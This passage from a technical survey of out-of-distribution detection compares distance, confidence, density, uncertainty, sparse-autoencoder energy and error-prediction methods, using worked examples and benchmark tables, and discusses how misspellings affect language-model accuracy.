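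The distance is also a poor sign of what is unfamiliar to the model, because it measures how much a text resembles a reference set that the researchers choose. Uppaal and colleagues never trained RoBERTa on the newsgroup posts, which were ID only because the team used them to calculate the averages. If they had used film reviews instead, the method would have flagged the newsgroup posts, with no change to the model.

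The HuffPost categories are more informative because the in-distribution and OOD articles share a publisher and a style. Hofmann and colleagues doubt that results on particular datasets show much about a detector's general ability, since most plausible kinds of OOD input remain untested.

### Why averaging loses information

Hofmann and colleagues built AP-OOD to fix a weakness in the usual practice of representing a text by the average of its token embeddings. In their example, each text has two tokens with two features each. The tokens are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in ID texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in OOD texts. Every text averages about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups, even though their individual tokens are clearly different.

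AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. For a learned vector w and a setting β, token z_s gets the weight:

a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_r exp(β w·z_r)

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products w·z for the ID tokens are 2 and −2, so the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of the products is 1.93. For the OOD tokens, both products and their average are 0. AP-OOD subtracts the corresponding value for the ID data as a whole, also about 1.93, from each average and squares the result. The ID text gets a distance of about 0 and the OOD text gets 3.7.

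The full method adds up such squared differences for many learned vectors. Training makes the distances small for ID texts, and a penalty stops the vectors from shrinking to zero. If β is 0, all tokens get equal weight. If there are also as many vectors as features, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

Varying β tests the pooling directly. On the articles in Ren and colleagues' summarisation task, AP-OOD had a mean AUROC of 84.1% with β at 0 and 98.7% with β at 0.5. In the main comparison, its mean FPR95 was 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method tested. The training used no OOD texts, but the researchers chose settings such as β using a separate collection of web text.

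### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They used the Pile as ID data, so OOD here means different from the model's own training data. This comes closer to measuring what is unfamiliar to the model than a test with an arbitrary reference set does.

| OOD data | AUROC, MD | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, AP-OOD | FPR95, perplexity | FPR95, AP-OOD |
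|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Chan posts | 35.27 | 65.05 | 87.97 | 72.66 | 88.34 |
| Company annual reports | 54.72 | 48.32 | 68.09 | 86.91 | 91.47 |
| Long-Covid articles | 75.50 | 89.51 | 91.79 | 68.60 | 40.34 |
| Clinical notes | 75.67 | 85.86 | 86.44 | 65.22 | 57.38 |
| Tweets | 97.86 | 99.22 | 99.08 | 2.85 | 1.52 |
| Mean | 67.81 | 77.59 | 86.67 | 59.25 | 55.81 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which was near-perfect for newsgroup posts, averaged only 67.81% here and ranked 4Chan posts as more familiar than the Pile. The models differ, but part of the reason is probably that the ID texts are so widely spread that few inputs are far from all of them.

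AUROC and FPR95 rank AP-OOD and perplexity in opposite orders on three of the five datasets. On 4Chan posts, AP-OOD is 23 points better by AUROC and 16 points worse by FPR95. Two invented detectors, each tested on 100 ID and 100 OOD texts, show how this can happen:

- Detector A gives 94 ID texts lower scores than every OOD text, and the other 6 higher scores than every OOD text. Its AUROC is 0.94. To accept 95 ID texts, it must accept one of those 6, and therefore all the OOD texts, so its FPR95 is 100%.
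- Detector B gives 30 OOD texts higher scores than every ID text and mixes the other 70 evenly among the ID texts. Its AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. When it accepts 95% of ID texts, it also accepts 95% of those 70, so its FPR95 is 66.5%.

AP-OOD resembles detector A on 4Chan posts, and perplexity resembles detector B. The most unusual 5% of Pile texts had higher AP-OOD scores than 88% of the 4Chan posts. This may be because the Pile is so varied that it contains a small share of very odd text.

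For a system that can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of ordinary inputs, perplexity is the better choice here because it would catch 27% of the 4Chan posts, compared with 12% for AP-OOD. If more false alarms are acceptable, AP-OOD is better. Averaged over all false-alarm rates above 5%, it catches about 92% of the posts, while perplexity averages at most 68%.

The other definition of FPR95 would reverse the ranking of the invented detectors. To catch 95% of OOD texts, detector A would wrongly flag 6% of ID texts and detector B about 93%.

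Averaging over datasets hides these differences. AP-OOD has the better mean on both measures, but its 3.4-point lead in FPR95 depends on the long-Covid articles. Without them, perplexity would have the lower mean, at 56.9% against 59.7% for AP-OOD.

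## A language-inference model that does not flag other datasets

Li and colleagues argue, mostly from experiments on images, that detection methods measure the wrong thing. Their one test on text uses a version of BART, a pretrained language model from Facebook, fine-tuned on MNLI to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

They set a threshold for each score so that it accepted 95% of MNLI pairs, then applied the thresholds to pairs from two other datasets. SNLI has the same labels as MNLI, but its text comes from image captions. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the label records whether the sentence contains the answer. The table shows the percentage of SNLI and QNLI pairs that each score wrongly accepted as ID. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels.

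| OOD data | MSP | Entropy | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| QNLI | 82.6 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 88.3 |

A score that ignored its input would accept 95% of everything, so none of the four beat chance on SNLI. On QNLI they did a little better but still accepted most of the pairs. (The paper's main text puts the QNLI figures above 92%, which doesn't match its own table.)

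MSP and entropy depend only on the differences between logits, while energy and the largest logit also depend on the arbitrary offset discussed earlier. On QNLI, the offset seems to have made detection worse.

Li and colleagues report no AUROCs for BART, and a model with a poor FPR95 can still have a good AUROC. However, Arora and colleagues also trained a classifier on MNLI, and its MSP detected SNLI with an AUROC of only 56.1%, although word counts separated the two datasets almost perfectly. BART's confidence is therefore probably a weak signal at other thresholds too.

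### Distance scores and the oracle bound

A distance score can fail because the network never learned features that distinguish ID from OOD inputs, as with the dogs and cats in the first section, or because hundreds of irrelevant features obscure the useful ones.

To separate these two causes, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD features, and tested it on held-out examples. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any score based on those features could achieve. A detector's shortfall then has two parts:

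1 − detector AUROC = (1 − oracle AUROC) + (oracle AUROC − detector AUROC)

They call the first part irreducible error. The second part is information that the features contain but the detector doesn't use.

In a text example from *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts, leaving out those about Mac hardware to use as OOD data. A linear oracle reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the model's representations, while the best detector fitted only to ID posts reached 0.57, which is 0.43 short of a perfect score. Only 0.09 of that shortfall was irreducible in Li and colleagues' sense, and the other 0.34 came from information in the representations that the detector did not use.

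The oracle has an advantage because it can learn the direction in which the OOD data has shifted. Balachandran proves that when OOD data differs from Gaussian ID data only in its average, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift but not its direction. In the previous section's example, where one of 512 features shifts by four standard deviations, an oracle that used only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.998, compared with about 0.64 for the Mahalanobis distance.

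Li and colleagues support this part of the argument with evidence from image classifiers. For two of the four networks they examined, the irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Performance improved only slowly with more pretraining. Even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data had an irreducible error of over 5% on photographs of unseen classes.

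"Irreducible" is a little too strong, though, because the oracle is linear and a more flexible classifier might find differences that it misses. On the HuffPost news categories described earlier, a word-count oracle even did worse than MSP. An oracle's score can therefore show that the information is present, but can't prove that it's missing.

A detector can also score badly because of a mistake in the benchmark. Balachandran found an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class. But the classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector's ID reference set included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The oracle's AUROC in the faulty test was 1.000, and he suggests treating a near-perfect oracle score alongside a very poor detector score as a warning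 sign.

### Confidence scores and ambiguous inputs

A classifier can have low confidence on an ambiguous ID input and high confidence on an OOD one. Li and colleagues demonstrated both with images. Many photographs in ImageNet contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and classifiers are less confident. When the researchers used only these photographs as ID data, the AUROC for detecting unseen classes was around 0.6. In another test, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Across 14 image networks and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

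The BART result is an example of high confidence on OOD inputs. If a caption describes a man playing a guitar and the second sentence says he is asleep, "contradiction" is an easy answer. The fact that the text came from a caption need not lower the classifier's confidence.

Combining confidence with distance doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and MSP on the same scale and added them. This helped many models detect images of textures but had no clear advantage on the other two OOD datasets. A combined score doesn't help when an OOD input has both ordinary features and an obvious label.

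### Why a density is not enough

A density model estimates p(x), the probability density of an input under the ID distribution. Low density may seem to be exactly what "unusual" means, but detection requires a comparison between two possible sources. By Bayes' rule:

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [ p_ood(x) / p_id(x) ] × [ P(OOD) / P(ID) ]

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ranking depends on the density ratio from the first section. An input with a low ID density can still be much more likely to be ID than OOD if its OOD density is even lower.

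Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers. ID numbers come from a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD numbers from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that we know the ID density exactly. It falls with distance from 0, so ranking numbers by low density means ranking them by |x|. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD number X is further from 0 than a random ID number Y:

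1. |X| is greater than |Y| when X − Y and X + Y have the same sign, because their product is X² − Y².
2. X − Y and X + Y are independent bell curves, each with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.
3. Each is therefore positive with probability 0.9214.
4. The probability that both are positive or both are negative is 0.9214² + 0.0786² = 0.855.

The density ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by x. The AUROC is then the probability that X is greater than Y, or 0.921. The difference from the density score's AUROC comes from numbers such as −2. The ID density is the same at −2 and 2, so a density score gives both numbers the same score. The ratio is 7.4 at 2 but 0.0025 at −2, because the OOD distribution almost never produces a number that low.

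No other score could have an AUROC above 0.921. Paplhám and colleagues point out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the density ratio catches the most OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate, so it gives the highest possible ROC curve and AUROC.

A worse model of the ID data can also be a better detector. In the next table, we score the same numbers with a bell curve centred in the wrong place. Loss of fit is the average drop in log-density on ID data compared with the correct model.

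| Centre of the model | Loss of fit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| far below 0 | very large | 0.921 |

The models centred at 1 and −1 fit the ID data equally badly, but on this task one is useless as a detector and the other is nearly perfect. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with image features, where replacing the fitted covariance with a cruder one worsened the fit to the ID data but improved detection of unseen classes.

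In this example, however, moving the model to the left helps only because the OOD numbers are on the right. If OOD numbers were equally likely to come from curves centred at −2 and 2, the density ratio would rise with |x|. The exact ID density would then give the best possible ranking, and 0.855 would be the limit for any detector. Density is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the OOD data, though it can be far from the best for a particular kind of OOD data.

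A density can also reflect details that have nothing to do with the task. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the ID data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's. Someone using the model to detect other species would get many false alarms about dogs.

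Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is the principled method for detection, not just a fix for densities that fail. The Llama 2 detector in the previous section uses such a ratio, and its weaker result on spam text messages shows that the method depends on having a good stand-in for the OOD data.

### Training with outliers

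Researchers can teach a classifier about OOD data by supplying examples of it. One such method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be unsure about unrelated examples. In Li and colleagues' test with small photographs, this improved detection of most unfamiliar classes, but not of handwritten digits.

It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on photographs of familiar classes that came from other sources or had artificial distortions. Training a classifier to give low confidence on outliers can also lower its confidence on a blurred photograph of a truck. If the shop's engineers used tweets as outliers for their review classifier, they would train it to give low confidence on tweets that it could already label correctly. An improvement in AUROC can therefore come with a larger ID-OOD gap.

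Liu and colleagues trained with outliers using the energy score and found that accuracy hardly changed, but they measured it on ID images. Li and colleagues found that ID accuracy fell too, so the loss of accuracy probably depends on the training method as well as the test data.

Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

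### Epistemic uncertainty

Some researchers hope to avoid the need for outliers by measuring a particular kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, such as a review that is half praise and half complaint. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and it should be high far from the training examples. In a common formulation, measured with entropy:

total uncertainty = aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty

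Researchers often estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by training several classifiers and comparing their predictions. Suppose two sentiment classifiers both give a mixed review a 50% probability of being positive. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For a strange tweet, one classifier gives 99% and the other 1%. The average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but each classifier alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits are epistemic. MSP calculated from the average would be 0.5 for both texts.

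Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates. With unlimited ID data, only one set of parameters would remain plausible, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though OOD inputs would still exist. In their test, a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew.

This argument assumes that ID data determines every parameter. If a word never appears in the shop's reviews, no number of those reviews will remove the uncertainty about its weight in a simple word-based classifier. Li and colleagues' test was more favourable to their argument because they trained only a final layer on features from an existing network.

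Epistemic uncertainty can still work well in practice. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) tested classifiers whose labels have a natural order. It found that epistemic uncertainty was clearly the best OOD signal for ensembles of neural networks on every dataset, though it wasn't always the best for ensembles of decision trees.

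### Does it matter that BART accepts SNLI?

Missing a shift is only a problem if the classifier does badly on the new data. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested BART-large, also fine-tuned on MNLI, and found an accuracy of 90.10% on MNLI and 87.55% on SNLI. A gap of 2.55 points is small, so accepting nearly all of SNLI seems sensible. (Li and colleagues report a higher MNLI accuracy for their BART model, 96.3%, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.)

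Average accuracy could hide less reliable reasoning, which Arakelyan and colleagues also tested. For pairs that BART had labelled correctly, they generated up to five paraphrases of the second text and checked whether any of them changed BART's label. At least one did for 12.35% of MNLI pairs and 15.52% of SNLI pairs. BART was therefore less stable on SNLI, but the difference is again small.

Failing to flag the adversarial dataset ANLI would be more worrying than failing to flag SNLI, because BART's accuracy on ANLI's three parts was between 31.6% and 46.2%, where guessing would give about 33%. Testing whether BART's confidence falls on ANLI would be more informative about its safety than the SNLI result.

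The same defence doesn't work for QNLI. A question can't follow from a statement or contradict it, so MNLI's labels don't really apply. BART may predict a label confidently, but that label doesn't show whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which is what QNLI tests. Arora and colleagues left this kind of mismatch out of their experiments because users usually know what task a system is for. That is reasonable when a person chooses the tool, but less so when an automated system passes text between programs.

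Missed shifts can be harmful even when the labels stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests models that process computer code. One shift greatly reduced performance, yet every detector for the classification tasks had an AUROC below 59%. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes take an input outside a model's reliable range without changing its correct label, and recommends flagging such inputs and discarding the predictions.

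### Pretraining and useful benchmarks

One reply to Li and colleagues is that pretraining gives a model features it would never learn from the ID labels alone. Uppaal and colleagues confirmed that such features can exist when they detected other domains almost perfectly using RoBERTa before fine-tuning. BART also had extensive pretraining, but Li and colleagues computed their scores from its three output logits. A distance score computed from BART's representations might well have detected SNLI, although flagging it would have had little benefit.

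Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on varied data is useful. In their tests of 54 image models, better classifiers were generally better OOD detectors. But some of the largest gains came from models whose pretraining data included the collection the OOD photographs came from. Those photographs were OOD only relative to the fine-tuning data, a problem that also affects most language models.

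Another reply is that detectors do respond to the changes that matter most. Long et al. (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, varied the amount of semantic shift in images and found that most detectors improved significantly as it increased. A score can be useful without measuring the density ratio, as long as the inputs it flags are the ones the classifier can't handle. But some detectors also flagged images with large changes in style, so a high score didn't always mean the class was new.

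### Detecting errors instead of shift

Researchers who want a monitor to stop wrong answers can measure directly how well it does so. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) recommend judging a monitor by whether it discards incorrect predictions, wherever the inputs came from. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. Their experiments showed that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection doesn't identify the best one for catching errors.

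Based on its accuracy on each dataset, BART would make about 99 errors on 1,000 MNLI pairs and 125 on 1,000 SNLI pairs. A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 1, would discard every SNLI pair, removing 125 errors along with 875 correct answers. Discarding half of all the pairs at random would remove about 112 errors, 13 fewer than the perfect OOD detector. A perfect error detector would remove all 224 errors and keep every correct answer.

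Predicting errors is also hard on unfamiliar text. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) studies systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Its models were too confident on OOD questions, so they declined too few of them. Adding a second model, called a calibrator, trained on a mixture of ID and known OOD questions to predict errors, gave better results. This helped even when the test questions came from a different OOD source, which is more encouraging than the results for outlier exposure. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) found that newer methods improved only negligibly on MSP for OOD text, and sometimes did worse.

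Error prediction and OOD detection can also complement each other. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares them on recordings of brain activity. On ordinary recordings, rejecting those with low MSP improved performance, while the shift detector barely changed it. When the researchers added artificially distorted recordings, MSP still accepted most of them, and performance on the accepted recordings was 69.3%. The shift detector accepted about half of the mixture, with performance of 80.7%. MSP was better at finding hard examples of a familiar kind, while the shift detector caught inputs on which the classifier was wrong with high confidence.

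### Measuring avoidable error

Paplhám and colleagues go a step further and separate errors that a better model could avoid from those that no model could. They call the avoidable part regret:

regret = expected error of the model − expected error of the best possible model

Suppose that 70% of people would label a review positive. A model that answers "positive" has an expected error of 0.3, which is the lowest possible, so its regret is zero. A model that answers "negative" has an expected error of 0.7 and a regret of 0.4. If people split evenly, either answer has an expected error of 0.5 and no regret.

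The researchers propose using regret instead of AUROC on OOD data to evaluate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They remove the inputs with the highest estimated uncertainty first and plot the average regret of the remaining inputs against their share of the total. The area under this curve shows how well the estimate finds avoidable errors, on a scale where 0 is the best possible removal order and 1 is a random one.

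The right score depends on what the system is for. To reduce errors of every kind, it should reject inputs with a high total expected error, including those on which people disagree. To find where a better model would help, it should use regret alone. If there are limits on both, Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score is a weighted sum of unavoidable error and regret. They therefore ask researchers to state which decision an uncertainty estimate should support.

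In the experiments, ordinary error prediction usually agreed with regret much better than OOD detection did. The rank correlation between error prediction and regret was 0.96 on the image dataset from the first section where rankings by OOD detection and by avoidable error were almost unrelated. On one other image dataset, the correlation fell to 0.25 when the networks learned from the full range of people's labels instead of a single label per image.

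Regret is harder to measure than AUROC because it requires labels from many people for every input. All of the experiments used images. Someone could apply the method to BART by collecting labels from many people for each MNLI and SNLI pair. This would not work for QNLI pairs, because none of MNLI's labels would be correct for them. For inputs like these, a system still needs a way to detect that the task has changed.

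## Misspelt text: performance and internal signals measured together

Datasets such as MNLI and SNLI differ in many ways. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues varied only the share of misspelt words and measured both accuracy and internal activity. Here, OOD text is a misspelt version of the correctly spelt original.

Each misspelling swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter with one near it on the keyboard, or changes some capitals. Numerals were left unchanged because a wrong digit could make a maths question unanswerable. Each misspelt question therefore has a correctly spelt version with the same answer. BOSS and the review datasets don't have such pairs.

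### What a sparse autoencoder does

In Llama 3.1 8B, a token's representation at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, and any one of them is usually hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a 2023 paper, applied this older idea, called sparse dictionary learning, to the activations of language models. In symbols:

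z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Here x is the token's representation. The encoder (W and b) turns it into a longer list z, and ReLU replaces any negative values with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Multiplying the directions by their strengths and adding them up gives x̂, an approximation of x. The SAE for Llama has 65,536 features, most of them at zero for any given token.

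Training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term rewards an accurate approximation and the second a sparse one. If x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the SAE could use the first two directions with strengths of 3 and 4, or the third alone with a strength of 5. Both options reproduce x exactly, but the penalty is 7λ with two directions and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature.

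An extra active feature may not correspond to any idea that a person would recognise, although Suresh and colleagues call the features "concepts". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), baselines that fix the features' directions or activation patterns at random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

### The energy formula

An SAE can respond to unusual text in two ways: by approximating it badly, or by using features that are rarely active. Sparse-autoencoder energy, which is unrelated to the energy score computed from logits, adds the two:

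F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

In the first term, s is the median error on the SAE's training data, so an ordinary token contributes about 1. In the second term, pᵢ is how often feature i was active in that data. The logarithm is 4.6 for a feature active 1% of the time, 0 at 50% and −2.2 at 90%, so rare features raise the energy and very common ones lower it.

Suppose "dog" has the median error and activates one feature with p = 0.5. Its energy is 1. If "dgo" has twice the median error and also activates a feature with p = 0.01 at a strength of 2, its energy is 2 + 2 × 4.6 = 11.2.

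The formula for the score uses the strengths of the active features, although Suresh and colleagues describe the score as a combination of the error and the number of active features. One rare feature at a strength of 4 adds as much as two equally rare features at a strength of 2 each.

The values of s and pᵢ also depend on the data used to train the SAE. Llama's SAE was trained on chatbot conversations, which are much narrower than Llama's own training data. A high energy for Llama therefore means the text is unlike those conversations, which doesn't necessarily mean it is unfamiliar to Llama.

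### A small model trained on clean stories

To get a clear case of unfamiliar text, the researchers trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-generated stories that should contain almost no misspellings. The model processes one character at a time, so a misspelling can't change how a word splits into tokens.

They then misspelt new stories and counted the different SAE features active in the model's layer 6. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher than for the clean stories when every word was misspelt. Mean energy rose from 527.9 for clean text to 568.7 when half the words were misspelt.

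Changes of style had a similar effect. Mean energy was 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. By this measure, correctly spelt Shakespeare looked more unusual than stories with half their words misspelt. Energy can show that text differs from TinyStories, but not how it differs.

The table shows how well three scores separated clean stories from misspelt ones. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model's predictions are.

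| Score | AUROC, 20% of words misspelt | AUROC, 80% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At an 80% misspelling rate, an energy threshold two standard deviations above the clean average accepted 97.7% of clean stories and flagged 99.8% of misspelt ones. At 20%, the energy distributions overlapped enough that a random clean story had higher energy than a random misspelt one almost a fifth of the time.

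Energy also helped identify useful training data. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelt stories into ten equal groups by energy and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies trained on higher-energy groups generally learned more about misspelt text, with a final loss about 3% lower than that of the copy trained on the lowest group. This is some evidence that energy reflects what the model has yet to learn. The researchers also say that energy gave a lower loss than the other scores in every group, but their table doesn't allow a direct comparison because it gives each loss as a percentage of the loss for the same score's lowest group.

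### Three scores that barely agree

With 20% of words misspelt, the correlation between any two of the three scores was at most 0.09 in absolute value. Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that energy captures something distinctive. But we would also expect low correlations from weak detectors, since a score with an AUROC of 0.573 is mostly noise.

A rough calculation can help separate the two explanations. Assume that each score follows a bell curve, equally wide for clean and misspelt stories. An AUROC of A then means that the two averages are d standard deviations apart, where d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A) and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard bell curve. Now suppose that two scores have nothing in common except that misspelt stories tend to score higher on both. In an even mix of clean and misspelt stories, their correlation would be:

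r = [ d₁ / √(4 + d₁²) ] × [ d₂ / √(4 + d₂²) ]

The next table compares this with the reported correlations.

| Pair of scores | 20%, reported | 20%, expected | 80%, reported | 80%, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and entropy | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Energy and Mahalanobis distance | −0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Entropy and Mahalanobis distance | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

If the samples were an even mix of clean and misspelt stories, the scores consistently rank misspelt stories as more unusual than clean ones but otherwise show little agreement. The higher correlations at 80% don't show that the scores rank the same misspelt stories as the most unusual.

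Energy and Mahalanobis distance both detect 20% misspelling fairly well, yet their correlation is slightly negative. Two good measures of a single quality, unfamiliarity, should agree more than that. Combining them could still be useful, because two scores with these AUROCs and independent errors would together give an AUROC of about 0.87.

### How much accuracy do misspellings cost?

The researchers measured performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They misspelt words in the questions but not in the instructions or the worked examples given to Llama. They also used MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid questions that models may have memorised.

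For comparison, an independent test in *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) covers the same version of Llama with and without instruction tuning. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned model.

| Experiment | Model | Test | Words misspelt | Clean accuracy | Misspelt accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 5% | 66.7 | 51.0 | 15.7 |
| Suresh | GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 5% | 82.10 | 74.85 | 7.25 |
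| Suresh | GPT-5-thinking-nano | MMLU | 5% | 91.26 | 86.45 | 4.81 |
| Suresh | GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 75% | 82.10 | 68.78 | 13.32 |
| Suresh | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-CF | 75% | 53.7 | 46.3 | 7.4 |
| Suresh | GPT-4o mini | MMLU-CF | 75% | 65.3 | 59.5 | 5.8 |
| Kodavali and Singh | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 10% | 68.02 | 66.22 | 1.80 |
| Kodavali and Singh | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 50% | 68.02 | 60.89 | 7.13 |

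The drops at 5% are surprisingly large, given that 5% of a 40-word question is only two words. GPT-4o mini lost more accuracy between 0% and 5% than between 5% and 75%, and Llama lost twice as much on MMLU at 5% as on MMLU-CF at 75%.

Memorisation could explain part of this, but Kodavali and Singh used ordinary MMLU too, and both versions of Llama lost only 1.8 points at 10%. It seems more likely that something else differed between the clean and misspelt runs in the first experiment, such as the prompt format or the way a program extracted the answers. The MMLU-CF results are closer to the independent ones and probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

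Other experiments also differ on how much misspellings lower accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that they lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping letters in 10% of the words in GSM8K maths problems lowered Llama's accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a control experiment in the same paper, with the same model and rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%.

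It is also unclear whether reasoning helps. In Romanou and colleagues' tests of misspellings, missing words and extra spaces, writing out the steps reduced Claude's average drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, no longer OpenAI's leading model, on four reasoning benchmarks with keyboard errors in 10% of words. Its average score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it.

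### Unfamiliar words, broken words and lost information

If unfamiliarity causes the drop, misspellings should do less harm when similar ones appeared in the model's training data. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this by comparing typing errors modelled on real keyboards with arbitrary changes of letters. With 70% of words altered, a small Gemma model solved 38.8% of maths problems with the keyboard-based errors and 12.0% with the arbitrary ones. But it solved only 16.4% with real errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history, so realism can't be the whole explanation. The keyboard-based method also never altered numbers or number words, which may have made the maths easier.

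The evidence on training data is also mixed. In Kodavali and Singh's experiment, Phi-3.5-mini had the largest MMLU drop of the 12 models, 10.6 points at 50%. They suggest this is because its synthetic and filtered training data contained few errors. But they give the same explanation for Phi-4, which lost 6.8 points, slightly less than the instruction-tuned Llama.

Zhu and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. Most language models split a misspelt word into unusual tokens, which have the wrong content and also draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. Adding filler such as "um", which lengthens a question without breaking up its words, hardly affected accuracy. Errors typical of scanned documents broke up more words than swapped letters did but caused little harm, perhaps because the resulting pieces were familiar.

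On MMLU-CF, the number of active features in Llama rose by up to 10.2% at the highest rate of misspelling. Part of that rise could come from longer input, since misspelt words produce more tokens, and more tokens give more features a chance to be active. The results from the character-level GPT-2 rule out this explanation for that model, but not for Llama.

Misspelling can also destroy information. Swapping two letters turns "causal" into "casual", which could make a statistics question unanswerable, and a detector would find no odd spelling to flag. Such loss seems to be rare when the misspelling rate is moderate. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the altered Brittlebench questions that were judged kept all the crucial information, though Brittlebench also includes milder changes such as added spaces.

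### Does the internal signal predict mistakes?

At each rate of misspelling, Suresh and colleagues averaged Llama's accuracy and feature count over the whole test. As the rate rose, accuracy fell and the count increased. A spell-checker's error count would also have risen, so this pattern doesn't show that the extra features caused the mistakes. A more informative test would compare questions with the same number of misspellings and check whether Llama got the high-energy ones wrong more often.

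The relation between internal signals and lost accuracy is probably modest, because the harm depends heavily on which words are misspelt. Zhu and colleagues used maths problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Misspelling the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while misspelling an equal length of the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5. Energy averaged over all the tokens could be much the same in both cases.

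Another of their tests used problems that the models had solved before the letters were swapped. When a swap changed a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when no number changed. A changed number is also hard to detect, because swapping the digits of 25 gives 52, which is an equally ordinary number.

### Repairing speech transcripts

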